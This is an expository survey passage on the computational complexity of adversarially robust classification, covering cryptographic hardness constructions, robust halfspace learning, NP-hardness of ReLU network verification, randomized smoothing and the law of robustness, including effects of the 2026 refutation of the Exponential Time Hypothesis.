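Learning with errors is a problem about lattices, the regular grids of points that also underlie the new encryption standards. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its Claude models, that solves certain problems on structured lattices in little more than polynomial time. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the US standards, but the panel expected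 the attack to improve. Degwekar and colleagues' tasks use random lattices without that structure.

### Would a natural task be this hard?

Every task above is artificial, so the constructions don't directly show whether robust classifiers for photographs are too hard to compute. Bubeck and colleagues called whether their thesis holds for natural tasks the most important open question about it. They observed that the question is hard even to state precisely, because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

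Degwekar and colleagues turned the question around and asked what would follow if a natural task had this property. They call the answer a "win-win" result, because either an efficient learner can find a robust classifier or the task provides a new source of cryptography. The proof considers the inputs of each class after the attacker has perturbed them:

1. A robust classifier exists, so the two sets of perturbed inputs are very different. If it is right 90% of the time on each class, the two distributions are at least 0.8 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.
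2. No efficient learner can tell them apart reliably, because it could otherwise classify perturbed inputs.
3. A standard theorem turns any two distributions that are far apart but hard to distinguish, and that a program can generate efficiently, into a one-way function.

Some tasks would even give a form of public-key encryption. To send a secret bit, the sender generates an example of the class that represents it and perturbs the example as the attacker would. Only someone with the robust classifier can read the bit. This requires that anyone can generate new examples and that the designer can create the task together with its robust classifier. The second condition may be impossible to meet for naturally occurring tasks.

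Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying images led to public-key encryption. They therefore suggest that if natural tasks have robust classifiers, efficient algorithms for finding them probably exist but haven't been discovered yet. This favours the fourth explanation over the third.

Their suggestion is reasonable but goes beyond the theorem. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem does not rule out another source of them. The theorem also requires a single efficient attacker whose perturbations defeat every efficient learner, whereas the usual attacks on image networks use the gradients of the network being attacked. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether cryptography follows from attackers that adapt to the classifier in this way. Under the theorem, image classification could still be hard to learn robustly without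 having any cryptographic use.

### Linear classifiers

Robust learning is often efficient for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* for a wide range of perturbation sets, provided that some halfspace has zero robust error.

The proof uses the fact that the successful weight vectors form a convex set. If two weight vectors both give every perturbed training example a score with the right sign, their average does too. The ellipsoid method can find a point in such a set by starting with a region that contains the set and repeatedly cutting the region down. Each cut requires a training constraint that the current weights violate, which an attack provides by finding a perturbation that the current classifier gets wrong. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the best attack shifts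 every pixel as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example. The number of cuts grows only as $d^2 b$, where $b$ is the number of bits needed to write down the data and the solution.

The procedure resembles adversarial training but solves both nested problems exactly. The perturbation sets can be nonconvex, because a halfspace that classifies two perturbations of an example correctly also classifies every point between them correctly. The procedure needs an efficient way to test whether a point is in the convex hull of the perturbation set and, if not, to find a plane that separates the point from the hull. Montasser and colleagues proved that efficiently computing the robust error of a given halfspace also requires an efficient approximate version of this test.

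They also gave an efficient algorithm, for every $\ell_p$ norm, for data in which each label is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. When label errors can be arbitrary, even learning halfspaces without robustness is intractable under standard assumptions, so robustness is not the cause of the difficulty.

For these less regular errors, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi studied proper learners that must compete with the best halfspace at $\ell_2$ radius $\gamma$, when all inputs have length at most 1. In 2019, they gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the dimension but grows roughly like $2^{1/\gamma^2}$, which is about $10^{30}$ when $\gamma = 0.1$. Their nearly matching lower bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The algorithm still works, but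 the lower bound no longer rules out a much faster one. In 2020, they found that proper learning is harder under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations than under $\ell_2$ ones, again using an unproved hypothesis about running times.

Robust learning becomes intractable for classifiers only slightly more complex than halfspaces. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan about classifiers that use the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Ordinary learning of this class is efficient, but learning it robustly against $\ell_\infty$ attacks is intractable unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a small chance of wrongly answering "no". NP equalling RP would be almost as surprising as P equalling NP. The result partly addresses the complaint about artificial tasks, since quadratic classifiers are a standard class and involve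 no secret key, though the hard distributions are still worst cases.

For many classes, the remaining question is whether robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) can be done efficiently. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* shows that an efficient algorithm for RERM gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable case if the dual VC dimension is moderate. This guarantee does not cover adversarial training of neural networks, which only approximates RERM.

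### Attackers with limited computation

Computational hardness can also protect a classifier. Robust error counts every harmful perturbation, including those no attacker could find in a reasonable time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs classifiers that are vulnerable by this measure but safe from any attacker limited to polynomial time.

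One construction starts from any fragile classifier and attaches a digital signature to each input. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Each input then contains the original data, the signature, and the public key protected by an error-correcting code. The new classifier checks the signature and gives the fragile classifier's answer if it is valid. Otherwise, it gives no answer.

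An attacker who alters the data needs a new valid signature, which is infeasible to forge. Replacing the public key with one whose private key the attacker knows would take too many changes, because of the code. But an attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one works. Since signatures are short, the forged one adds few changes, so the new classifier is about as fragile as the old one against this attacker.

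Refusing to answer doesn't help a system that must always act, such as a car reading a traffic sign. For such systems, Garg and colleagues built a task with two labels in which each input contains many copies of a string. The string is a valid signature if the label is 1 and an invalid one if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to damage every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, or forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. The error rate is almost zero under efficient attacks but 50% under attacks with unlimited computation.

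Signatures exist if one-way functions do, but to obtain sufficiently short ones, Garg and colleagues assume that inverting the function takes exponential time. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis makes that assumption less secure but does not rule it out for functions that take large circuits to compute. The weaker assumption that inversion takes time $2^{n^c}$ for some constant $c > 0$ would also be enough.

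Some hardness assumption is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues proved that if efficient attackers succeed noticeably less often than computationally unlimited ones on inputs that can be generated efficiently, then some NP problems are hard on average, not only in the worst case. They left open whether the same conditions imply that one-way functions exist.

For photographs, the protection would require a trusted device to sign each image before an attacker could alter it. The difficulty of finding a harmful perturbation does not protect current image networks, since a few gradient steps are usually enough to find one.

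## How hard it is to check whether a given network is robust

Checking that a finished network is robust is a separate problem from finding a robust one. Verification means deciding whether any allowed perturbation of a given input changes the network's answer. A certificate is a proof that none does, and a failed attack is not such a proof. Unlike the learning tasks built on hidden directions or cryptographic keys, verification involves no secret information, since the verifier knows every parameter and the data distribution plays no part. Verification is still intractable in the worst case unless P equals NP.

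### Turning a formula into a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula satisfies every clause. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check and that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

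Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, turned such formulas into networks of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the construction needs three gadgets:

- "Not $x$" is $1 - x$.
- "$q_1$ or $q_2$ or $q_3$" is $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$. This is 0 if all three are 0, and the ReLU keeps it at exactly 1 if one or more are 1.
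- "And" adds up the clause values. All the clauses hold if the sum equals the number of clauses.

Take the formula "($a$ or $b$ or not $c$) and (not $a$ or not $b$ or $c$)". After simplification, its two clauses become

$$y_1 = 1 - \max(0,\; c - a - b), \qquad y_2 = 1 - \max(0,\; a + b - c - 1).$$

The choice $a = 1$, $b = c = 0$ gives $y_1 + y_2 = 2$, so it satisfies the formula. The choice $a = b = 0$, $c = 1$ fails the first clause, so $y_1 = 0$ and the sum is only 1. Three variables allow only eight choices, but 300 allow about $10^{90}$. The network still needs only one ReLU per clause.

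Network inputs can also be fractions. If every variable is 1/2, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, and every formula appears to be satisfied. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by computing $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ for each variable and requiring a result between 0 and $\epsilon$. The printed condition still allows them, because the result is 0 for every $x$ between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. Requiring a result of exactly $\epsilon$ works if $\epsilon$ is below 1/2, since only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ give that result. Sälzer and Lange later published a repaired proof of the theorem.

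*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a network that closes the loophole without extra conditions. The network counts a variable as partly true only if its value is above 1/2 and partly false only if it is below 1/2, so an input of all halves satisfies no clauses and scores 0. Any other input scores at most the number of clauses satisfied when its values are rounded to true or false.

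This turns 3-SAT into a question about robustness. For a formula with $m$ clauses, let the classifier output "yes" if the score is above $m - 1$ and "no" otherwise. The input whose coordinates are all 1/2 gets "no". If the formula can be satisfied, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size 1/2 reaches a satisfying assignment and changes the output to "yes". If the formula cannot be satisfied, no input gets "yes".

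Approximate answers are just as hard to get. The robust radius of an input is its distance to the nearest input with a different label. In this example, the radius is at most 1/2 if the formula can be satisfied and infinite if not, so an algorithm that estimated this radius to within a factor of a thousand for every network would solve 3-SAT.

### Narrow, shallow and noisy networks

Verifying a deep network remains hard even when every layer is narrow. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer. With six neurons per layer, the same is true for most smooth alternatives to the ReLU, even if the verifier is allowed to be wrong about borderline cases.

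A shallow network with few inputs looks easier to check. ReLUs divide the input space into regions on which the network is linear, and a verifier can check the regions one by one. A network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ neurons has roughly $n^d$ regions. For a thousand neurons, that is a million regions with two inputs but $10^{30}$ with ten. An algorithm whose running time grew like $2^d n^2$ would need about a billion steps with ten inputs. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm like this, with a running time in which $d$ does not appear in the exponent of $n$.

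Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm running in time $f(d)\,N^c$ can decide whether even a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $N$ is the size of the network, $f$ is any computable function and $c$ is a fixed power. The assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], is that no algorithm can find $k$ mutually connected points in a graph of $n$ points in time $f(k)\,n^c$. The proof encodes this search in a network whose number of inputs is proportional to $k$.

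They obtained similar results for the Lipschitz constant, which would give a quick certificate of robustness if it were small and easy to compute. Computing it exactly is hard for networks with one hidden layer, and with two hidden layers it is hard even to approximate within any constant factor. Both problems remain hard in the fixed-parameter sense. Some restricted designs avoid this difficulty. For input-convex networks, which can compute only convex functions, the constant under the $\ell_1$ norm can be computed in polynomial time.

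Perhaps hard networks depend on weights that line up exactly, so that a little random noise would make them easy. Noise does help with linear programming, where it explains why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its bad worst cases. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that it offers no such guarantee for verification:

1. Start with formulas of $m$ clauses that either can be satisfied completely or leave at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied whatever the choice. Telling the two kinds apart is already NP-hard.
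2. Build a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Its highest output is $m/3$ for the first kind and at most $0.3m$ for the second. A threshold halfway between these is about $0.017m$ from each.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. On average this moves the output by at most about $0.009m$, so the highest output stays on the same side of the threshold with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$.

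An exact verifier that runs in polynomial time on average on such noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Soltanalian notes that the noise is added to a worst-case network, so the theorem does not show that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

### Why attacking may be easier than defending

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) showed that attacking a ReLU network, which means finding a perturbation that changes the label, is NP-complete. Training the network to be robust on even a single input, which means finding parameters for which no perturbation changes the label, is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could solve any NP problem in one step.

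Robust training is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than attacking a network because its answers are harder to check. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed attack, but checking proposed parameters means showing that no attack exists, which is the verification problem again. If the levels of the hierarchy are distinct, as most complexity theorists believe, robust training would stay intractable in the worst case even for someone who could instantly find an attack whenever one existed.

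In the proof, the network's parameters represent some of a formula's variables and its inputs represent the others. A choice of parameters is robust if no input makes the formula true. The theorem also has to restrict which parameters are allowed. Otherwise, the trainer could set the last layer's weights to zero and get a classifier that is perfectly robust because it always gives the same answer. In real training, the need for accuracy rules this out.

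Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry between attack and defence helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. The logical difference is real, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. Attacking is also intractable in the worst case, yet a few gradient steps usually succeed against ordinary networks. Worst-case complexity classes therefore don't reliably indicate how hard attack or defence is in practice.

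Marro and Lombardi also found a way to reverse the asymmetry. Their defence, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input it receives and certifies the answer only if no perturbation within $\epsilon$ changes it. To get a wrong answer certified, an attacker has to find a wrongly labelled input whose whole neighbourhood also gets that label. This problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, whereas running the defence is only NP-hard. The defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input, so they present Counter-Attack as a proof of concept.

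Ordinary attacks could reduce the computation such checks need if their results come close to the exact answer. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven heuristic attacks with exact solutions on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The smallest harmful perturbation the pool found was, on average, between 2.04% and 4.65% larger than the true smallest one. The error was also predictable, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99 between the estimated and exact sizes.

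This suggests that strong attacks measure the robustness of small networks quite accurately. It is less clear that the same holds for large networks, whose exact robustness is usually too hard to compute.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

NP-hardness does not show how slow the best algorithm must be. For that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. The algorithm with which OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 runs, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, in time

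$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

times a polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, found by one of the company's Claude models.

The new running time is still far from polynomial, so 3-SAT remains NP-complete and P may still differ from NP. The results that lose support are those that used ETH to put a number on the running time:

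| Result | Assumption behind it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Noise on the weights does not make verification easy | No fast randomised algorithms for NP | Unaffected |
| Verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension $d$ | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unaffected |
| Verification takes time $n^{\Omega(d)}$, so checking every region is nearly optimal | ETH | Support lost |
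| Robust proper learning of halfspaces at radius $\gamma$ takes roughly $2^{1/\gamma^2}$ steps | ETH | Support lost |

The fourth row is from Froese and colleagues, whose September 2026 revision predates the refutation. The last row is the lower bound by Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi. Neither bound is known to be false. Fortnow points out that a hypothesis can be false while its consequences are true. The new algorithm does not by itself give a faster algorithm for either problem.

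Other assumptions can partly replace ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a hypothesis from 1990, which implies that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$, or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. Wurm's network grows only in proportion to the size of the formula, so under this hypothesis no algorithm can verify every network of $N$ neurons in time $2^{N^{0.99}}$.

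The bound $n^{\Omega(d)}$ needs a different replacement assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]*, describes one proposed by Stefan Szeider. It assumes that finding $k$ mutually connected points in a $k \times k$ grid, one in each row, takes as long as trying all $k^k$ choices, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to contradict this. If it is true, finding $k$ mutually connected points among $n$ takes time $n^{\Omega(k)}$, and Froese and colleagues' construction carries the bound over to verification.

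None of this makes a real network easier to verify. For a million variables, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the exponent would hardly fall even without the hidden constants. Those constants are also enormous. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

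### Exact verifiers in practice

Working verifiers avoid most of the search by calculating bounds. Suppose the network for the two-clause formula answers "yes" when $y_1 + y_2$ is above 1, and the input is $a = 1$, $b = c = 0$, with a score of 2. If each input can change by up to 0.2 but must stay between 0 and 1, then $c - a - b$ is at most $-0.6$, so the first ReLU is always off, and the second ReLU outputs at most 0.2. The score is therefore at least 1.8, which certifies the answer without any search.

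At a radius of 0.7, the same calculation allows the first ReLU to output up to 0.4 and the second up to 0.7. This gives a lower bound of 0.9 on the score, which is too low to certify robustness. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If the first ReLU is on, $c$ is greater than $a + b$, which forces the second one off, and the score is at least 1.6. If the first is off, the score is at least 1.3. Both bounds are high enough, so the input is robust at this radius too.

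Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases a verifier must check, but small perturbations leave few ReLUs undecided. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a 300-ReLU network for avoiding aircraft collisions. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at the smallest of five perturbation radii and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at the largest. For another input, Reluplex found a harmful perturbation at radius 0.05 and proved that none existed at 0.025.

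Later verifiers combine splitting with better bounds, and developers compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each robustness problem there specifies a box of allowed inputs and which outputs count as wrong. The verifier must find an allowed input that produces a wrong output or prove that none exists. Soltanalian cites the 2025 competition report as evidence that the tools keep improving but the benchmarks still differ greatly in difficulty. This is compatible with worst-case hardness, which requires only that every fast verifier fails on some networks.

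### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids the search by replacing the classifier with a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard analysis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

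Suppose the network answers "cat" on a share $p$ of all noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. An attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The share of "cat" answers falls fastest if a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's move, separates the "cat" answers from the rest. For that boundary to leave a share $p$ of the cloud on the "cat" side, it must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the probability below it. "Cat" therefore keeps its majority against every $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than

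$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 99\%$, the radius is 0.58. The argument does not depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for networks far too large for exact verifiers.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation because it has to estimate $p$. If the network labels all of 100 noisy copies "cat", then $p$ is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.375. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the lower limit on $p$ rises to 99.993% and the radius to 0.95. A thousand times as much computation gives a radius about 2.5 times as large. Smoothing repeats this computation for every input it certifies, whereas adversarial training needs extra computation only during training.

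The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier and has a small chance of being wrong. It also gives a weak guarantee against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. To certify that length with 100,000 copies, $\sigma$ must be at least 0.46, even if every copy gets the same label. The network would then have to recognise images with noise whose standard deviation is nearly half the range of pixel values.

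## The view that robust networks must be larger

Verification can show that a particular network is fragile, but a more robust network of the same size may not exist. Nakkiran suggests that robustness reduces accuracy because accurate classifiers can be simple while robust ones have to be more complex, so the networks people train may be too small. The evidence comes from constructed tasks, experiments in which only the larger networks became robust, and a theorem called the law of robustness. The theorem relates the number of parameters in a model to how stable the model can be when it fits noisy data.

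### A trade-off that exists only among simple classifiers

Nakkiran's first task is a version of Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model with a much stronger attacker. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each of $n$ coordinates independently equals the label 51% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 1/2.

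If $n = 40{,}000$, a classifier that adds up all the coordinates gets an average score of 800 with a standard deviation of 200, so it is wrong on about 0.003% of inputs. Random noise of up to 1/2 in every coordinate raises this error to only about 0.006%. But an attacker can lower the score by 20,000, so the classifier fails on practically every input. Adding up fewer coordinates limits the damage an attacker can do, at the expense of clean accuracy:

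| Coordinates used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 52% | 20% |
| 101 | 58% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 40,000 | 99.997% | Practically 0% |

Nakkiran proved that every classifier of this kind has the same trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. At a fixed attack size such as 1/2, a classifier with clean error $e$ has an accuracy under attack of at most $e^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. As the clean error approaches zero, so does the accuracy under attack.

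The limit here applies only to simple classifiers, whereas the bound that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their model, which has a similar form, applies to every possible classifier. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or $-1$ is wrong on about 0.003% of inputs with or without the attack. A researcher who tried only linear classifiers would see accuracy fall as robustness rose and might conclude that no classifier could be both accurate and robust on this data.

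Rounding is only slightly more complex than a linear classifier, but in Nakkiran's second task the gap in complexity is exponential. The task resembles Degwekar and colleagues' random-function task but has no error-correcting code. Each input is a random string $z$ of $n$ bits plus one extra number, 0 or $\epsilon$, that reveals the label. Once an attacker erases that number, a classifier has to compute a random function of $z$ to find the label.

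One objection is that the extra number stands out from the other coordinates, unlike any single pixel in a photograph. Nakkiran therefore gives a version in which every coordinate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The label appears only in the differences within certain pairs of coordinates. In each of these pairs, the second number equals the first if the label is 0 and is larger by $2\epsilon$ if the label is 1, wrapping around from 1 to 0. An attacker can make the difference $\epsilon$ in both cases by moving each number by $\epsilon/2$. Other pairs encode the bits of $z$ as differences of 0 or 1/2, which a small perturbation cannot hide.

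Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests replacing it with one that is hard only for neural networks of a certain size. The tasks prove that the explanation is possible, but they are not evidence that photographs have this structure.

### Networks too small for adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST. Their smallest network had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each network with and without attacks of $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3. Even small networks classified the digits accurately after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they gave the same answer for every image. As the networks grew, their loss on adversarial examples fell.

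Mądry and colleagues explain this with a drawing of two groups of points that a straight line can separate. If each point becomes a square that represents its perturbation set, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a more complicated boundary can separate the groups.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimated the sizes of these networks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, chance level for ten digits, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million.

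The results fit Nakkiran's explanation well, but they do not prove that small robust networks are impossible. Small networks might have robust parameter settings that adversarial training failed to find.

### One neuron for every example

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured an exact relation between size and stability. They considered networks with $m$ neurons of the form

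$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \psi(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $\psi$ is a fixed function such as the ReLU. The data are $n$ random points on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, each with a random label of $+1$ or $-1$. About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit all the labels, since each neuron has about $d$ adjustable weights. The conjecture is that every network that fits them has a Lipschitz constant of at least

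$$c\,\sqrt{n/m}$$

for some fixed $c > 0$. The smallest networks that fit the data would then have a Lipschitz constant of about $\sqrt d$, and reducing it to a value that does not grow with $d$ would take about $n$ neurons. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, 100 neurons could fit the labels with a Lipschitz constant of 10, but a constant of 1 would take 10,000 neurons.

One neuron per point is enough. Random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the neuron $10\max(0,\; x_i \cdot x - 0.9)$ outputs 1 at its own point $x_i$ and 0 at all the others. The regions where different neurons are active do not overlap, so multiplying each neuron by its label and adding the results gives a function that fits the data and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. If the conjecture is true, no network with far fewer neurons can be as stable.

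Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture when $n$ is close to $d$, and for the smallest networks with some polynomial choices of $\psi$. They also trained networks on 10,000 random points, in dimensions from 10 to 5,000, and recorded the steepest slope found among 1,000 random locations. With one neuron per point, this slope stayed about the same as $d$ increased. With $10n/d$ neurons, it grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt d$. These slopes are only a rough substitute for the Lipschitz constant, because a sample of locations can miss the steepest one.

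### Why a stable fit needs many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke proved a similar law for almost any model with $p$ parameters, including deep networks. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise, which is the part of the labels that no function of the input can predict. If a model's mean squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ by at least $\epsilon$ (a margin here, not a radius), then apart from constants and logarithms its Lipschitz constant is at least

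$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A two-layer network with $m$ neurons has about $md$ parameters, so $\sqrt{nd/p}$ becomes the conjecture's $\sqrt{n/m}$. A model whose Lipschitz constant does not grow with $n$ or $d$ needs about $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many as it needs to fit the labels alone.

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. In this setting, that means a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs from its average by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, where $c$ depends on the distribution. The proof is simplest when a model fits random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ exactly:

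1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$, and suppose its average is zero or less. To output $+1$, it must differ from its average by at least 1. If $d = 784$, $L = 5$ and $c = 1$, this happens at a random input with probability at most 3 in 10 million.
2. About half of the $n$ labels are $+1$, so the function has to achieve this at about $n/2$ random inputs. The probability is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. If the average is positive, the same argument applies to the labels of $-1$.
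3. A model with $p$ parameters can produce infinitely many functions, but a finite net of parameter values comes close to all of them. If the net contains $N$ functions, then $\ln N$ is proportional to $p$, up to a logarithm. The probability that any function in the net fits the data is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

With real data, most of each label is predictable. Each label is $y = g(x) + z$, where $g(x)$ is the predictable part and $z$ is the noise. The mean squared error of $f$ is the average of $(z + g - f)^2$. The average of $z^2$ is close to $\sigma^2$, the average of $zg$ is close to zero, and the average of $(g-f)^2$ cannot be negative. An error below $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$ therefore requires the average of $zf$ to be at least about $\epsilon/2$, so the model's outputs must correlate with the noise. A single stable function is nearly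 constant on most inputs, so it is very unlikely to correlate this much with the noise by chance. Step 3 then applies as before.

For random points on a sphere, the requirement of $nd$ parameters is essentially the best possible. A model can store all the training examples, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, and surround each one with a smooth bump whose height is the example's label. Storing only a projection of each example onto fewer dimensions uses fewer parameters but increases the Lipschitz constant at the rate in the theorem.

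The constants in the proof are too weak for the theorem to give a meaningful bound for networks of practical size. One version gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of about $\frac{\epsilon}{100}\sqrt{nd/(c \ln N)}$. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Even if $\epsilon$ and $c$ are both 1, this bound falls below 1 once $\ln N$ exceeds about 4,700, which a model with a few thousand parameters can reach. Any comparison with real networks must therefore assume that the true constants are much closer to 1.

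### Comparing the law with real networks

Bubeck and Sellke made that assumption and compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results, calling the exercise highly speculative. They replaced $d$ with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. The law then requires about 1 million to 10 million parameters. The networks in the experiments became robust at between about 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The traditional rule of one parameter per training example gives only 60,000.

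The law comes closer to the experimental results than the traditional rule does, but this is weak evidence for the law. The predicted range spans a factor of ten because nobody knows the right effective dimension, and most of the improvement in robustness happened at 200,000 parameters, below that range. With $d = 784$, the prediction would be 47 million parameters, about 15 times the size of a network that was 95% accurate under attack. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the law concerns the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of a model that fits its training data.

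Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which has about 14 million photographs with roughly 200,000 values each. Assuming that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of values per photograph, they calculated that a robust model needs between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion. They suggested that robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet because the networks were too small.

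However, one of the estimates Bubeck and Sellke cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at only about 40. The law would then require about 560 million parameters, which is within the range already in use. They note that 40 may be too low, because a small, tightly packed set of images can behave as if its dimension were higher. But the prediction depends so much on the choice of dimension that the law cannot show whether those networks were too small.

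### Unlimited weights

The counting in step 3 requires some limit on the size of the parameters, because a single large enough number can encode any amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke showed that without such a limit, the law can fail for three-layer networks. Their example network has one adjustable parameter. The signs of an input's coordinates divide the sphere into $2^d$ regions, and the value of the parameter selects one of the $2^{2^d}$ ways to label those regions. For up to $2^d/100$ random training points, some value labels at least three quarters of them correctly, while the network's Lipschitz constant is only about $d^{3/2}$.

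Ignoring constant factors, if $d = 30$, the network can fit most of 10.7 million random labels with a Lipschitz constant of about 160, while the law with $p = 1$ would require about 18,000. But the parameter can have more than 300 million digits, and the construction depends on an activation function that Bubeck and Sellke could not describe explicitly. Practical networks store each weight in a few bytes, so the example does not apply to them.

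The original conjecture for two-layer networks had no limit on the weights. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to a logarithm for ReLUs and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations. For exact fits, the Lipschitz constant is at least a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m \log(Cmnd)}},$$

where $C$ is another constant.

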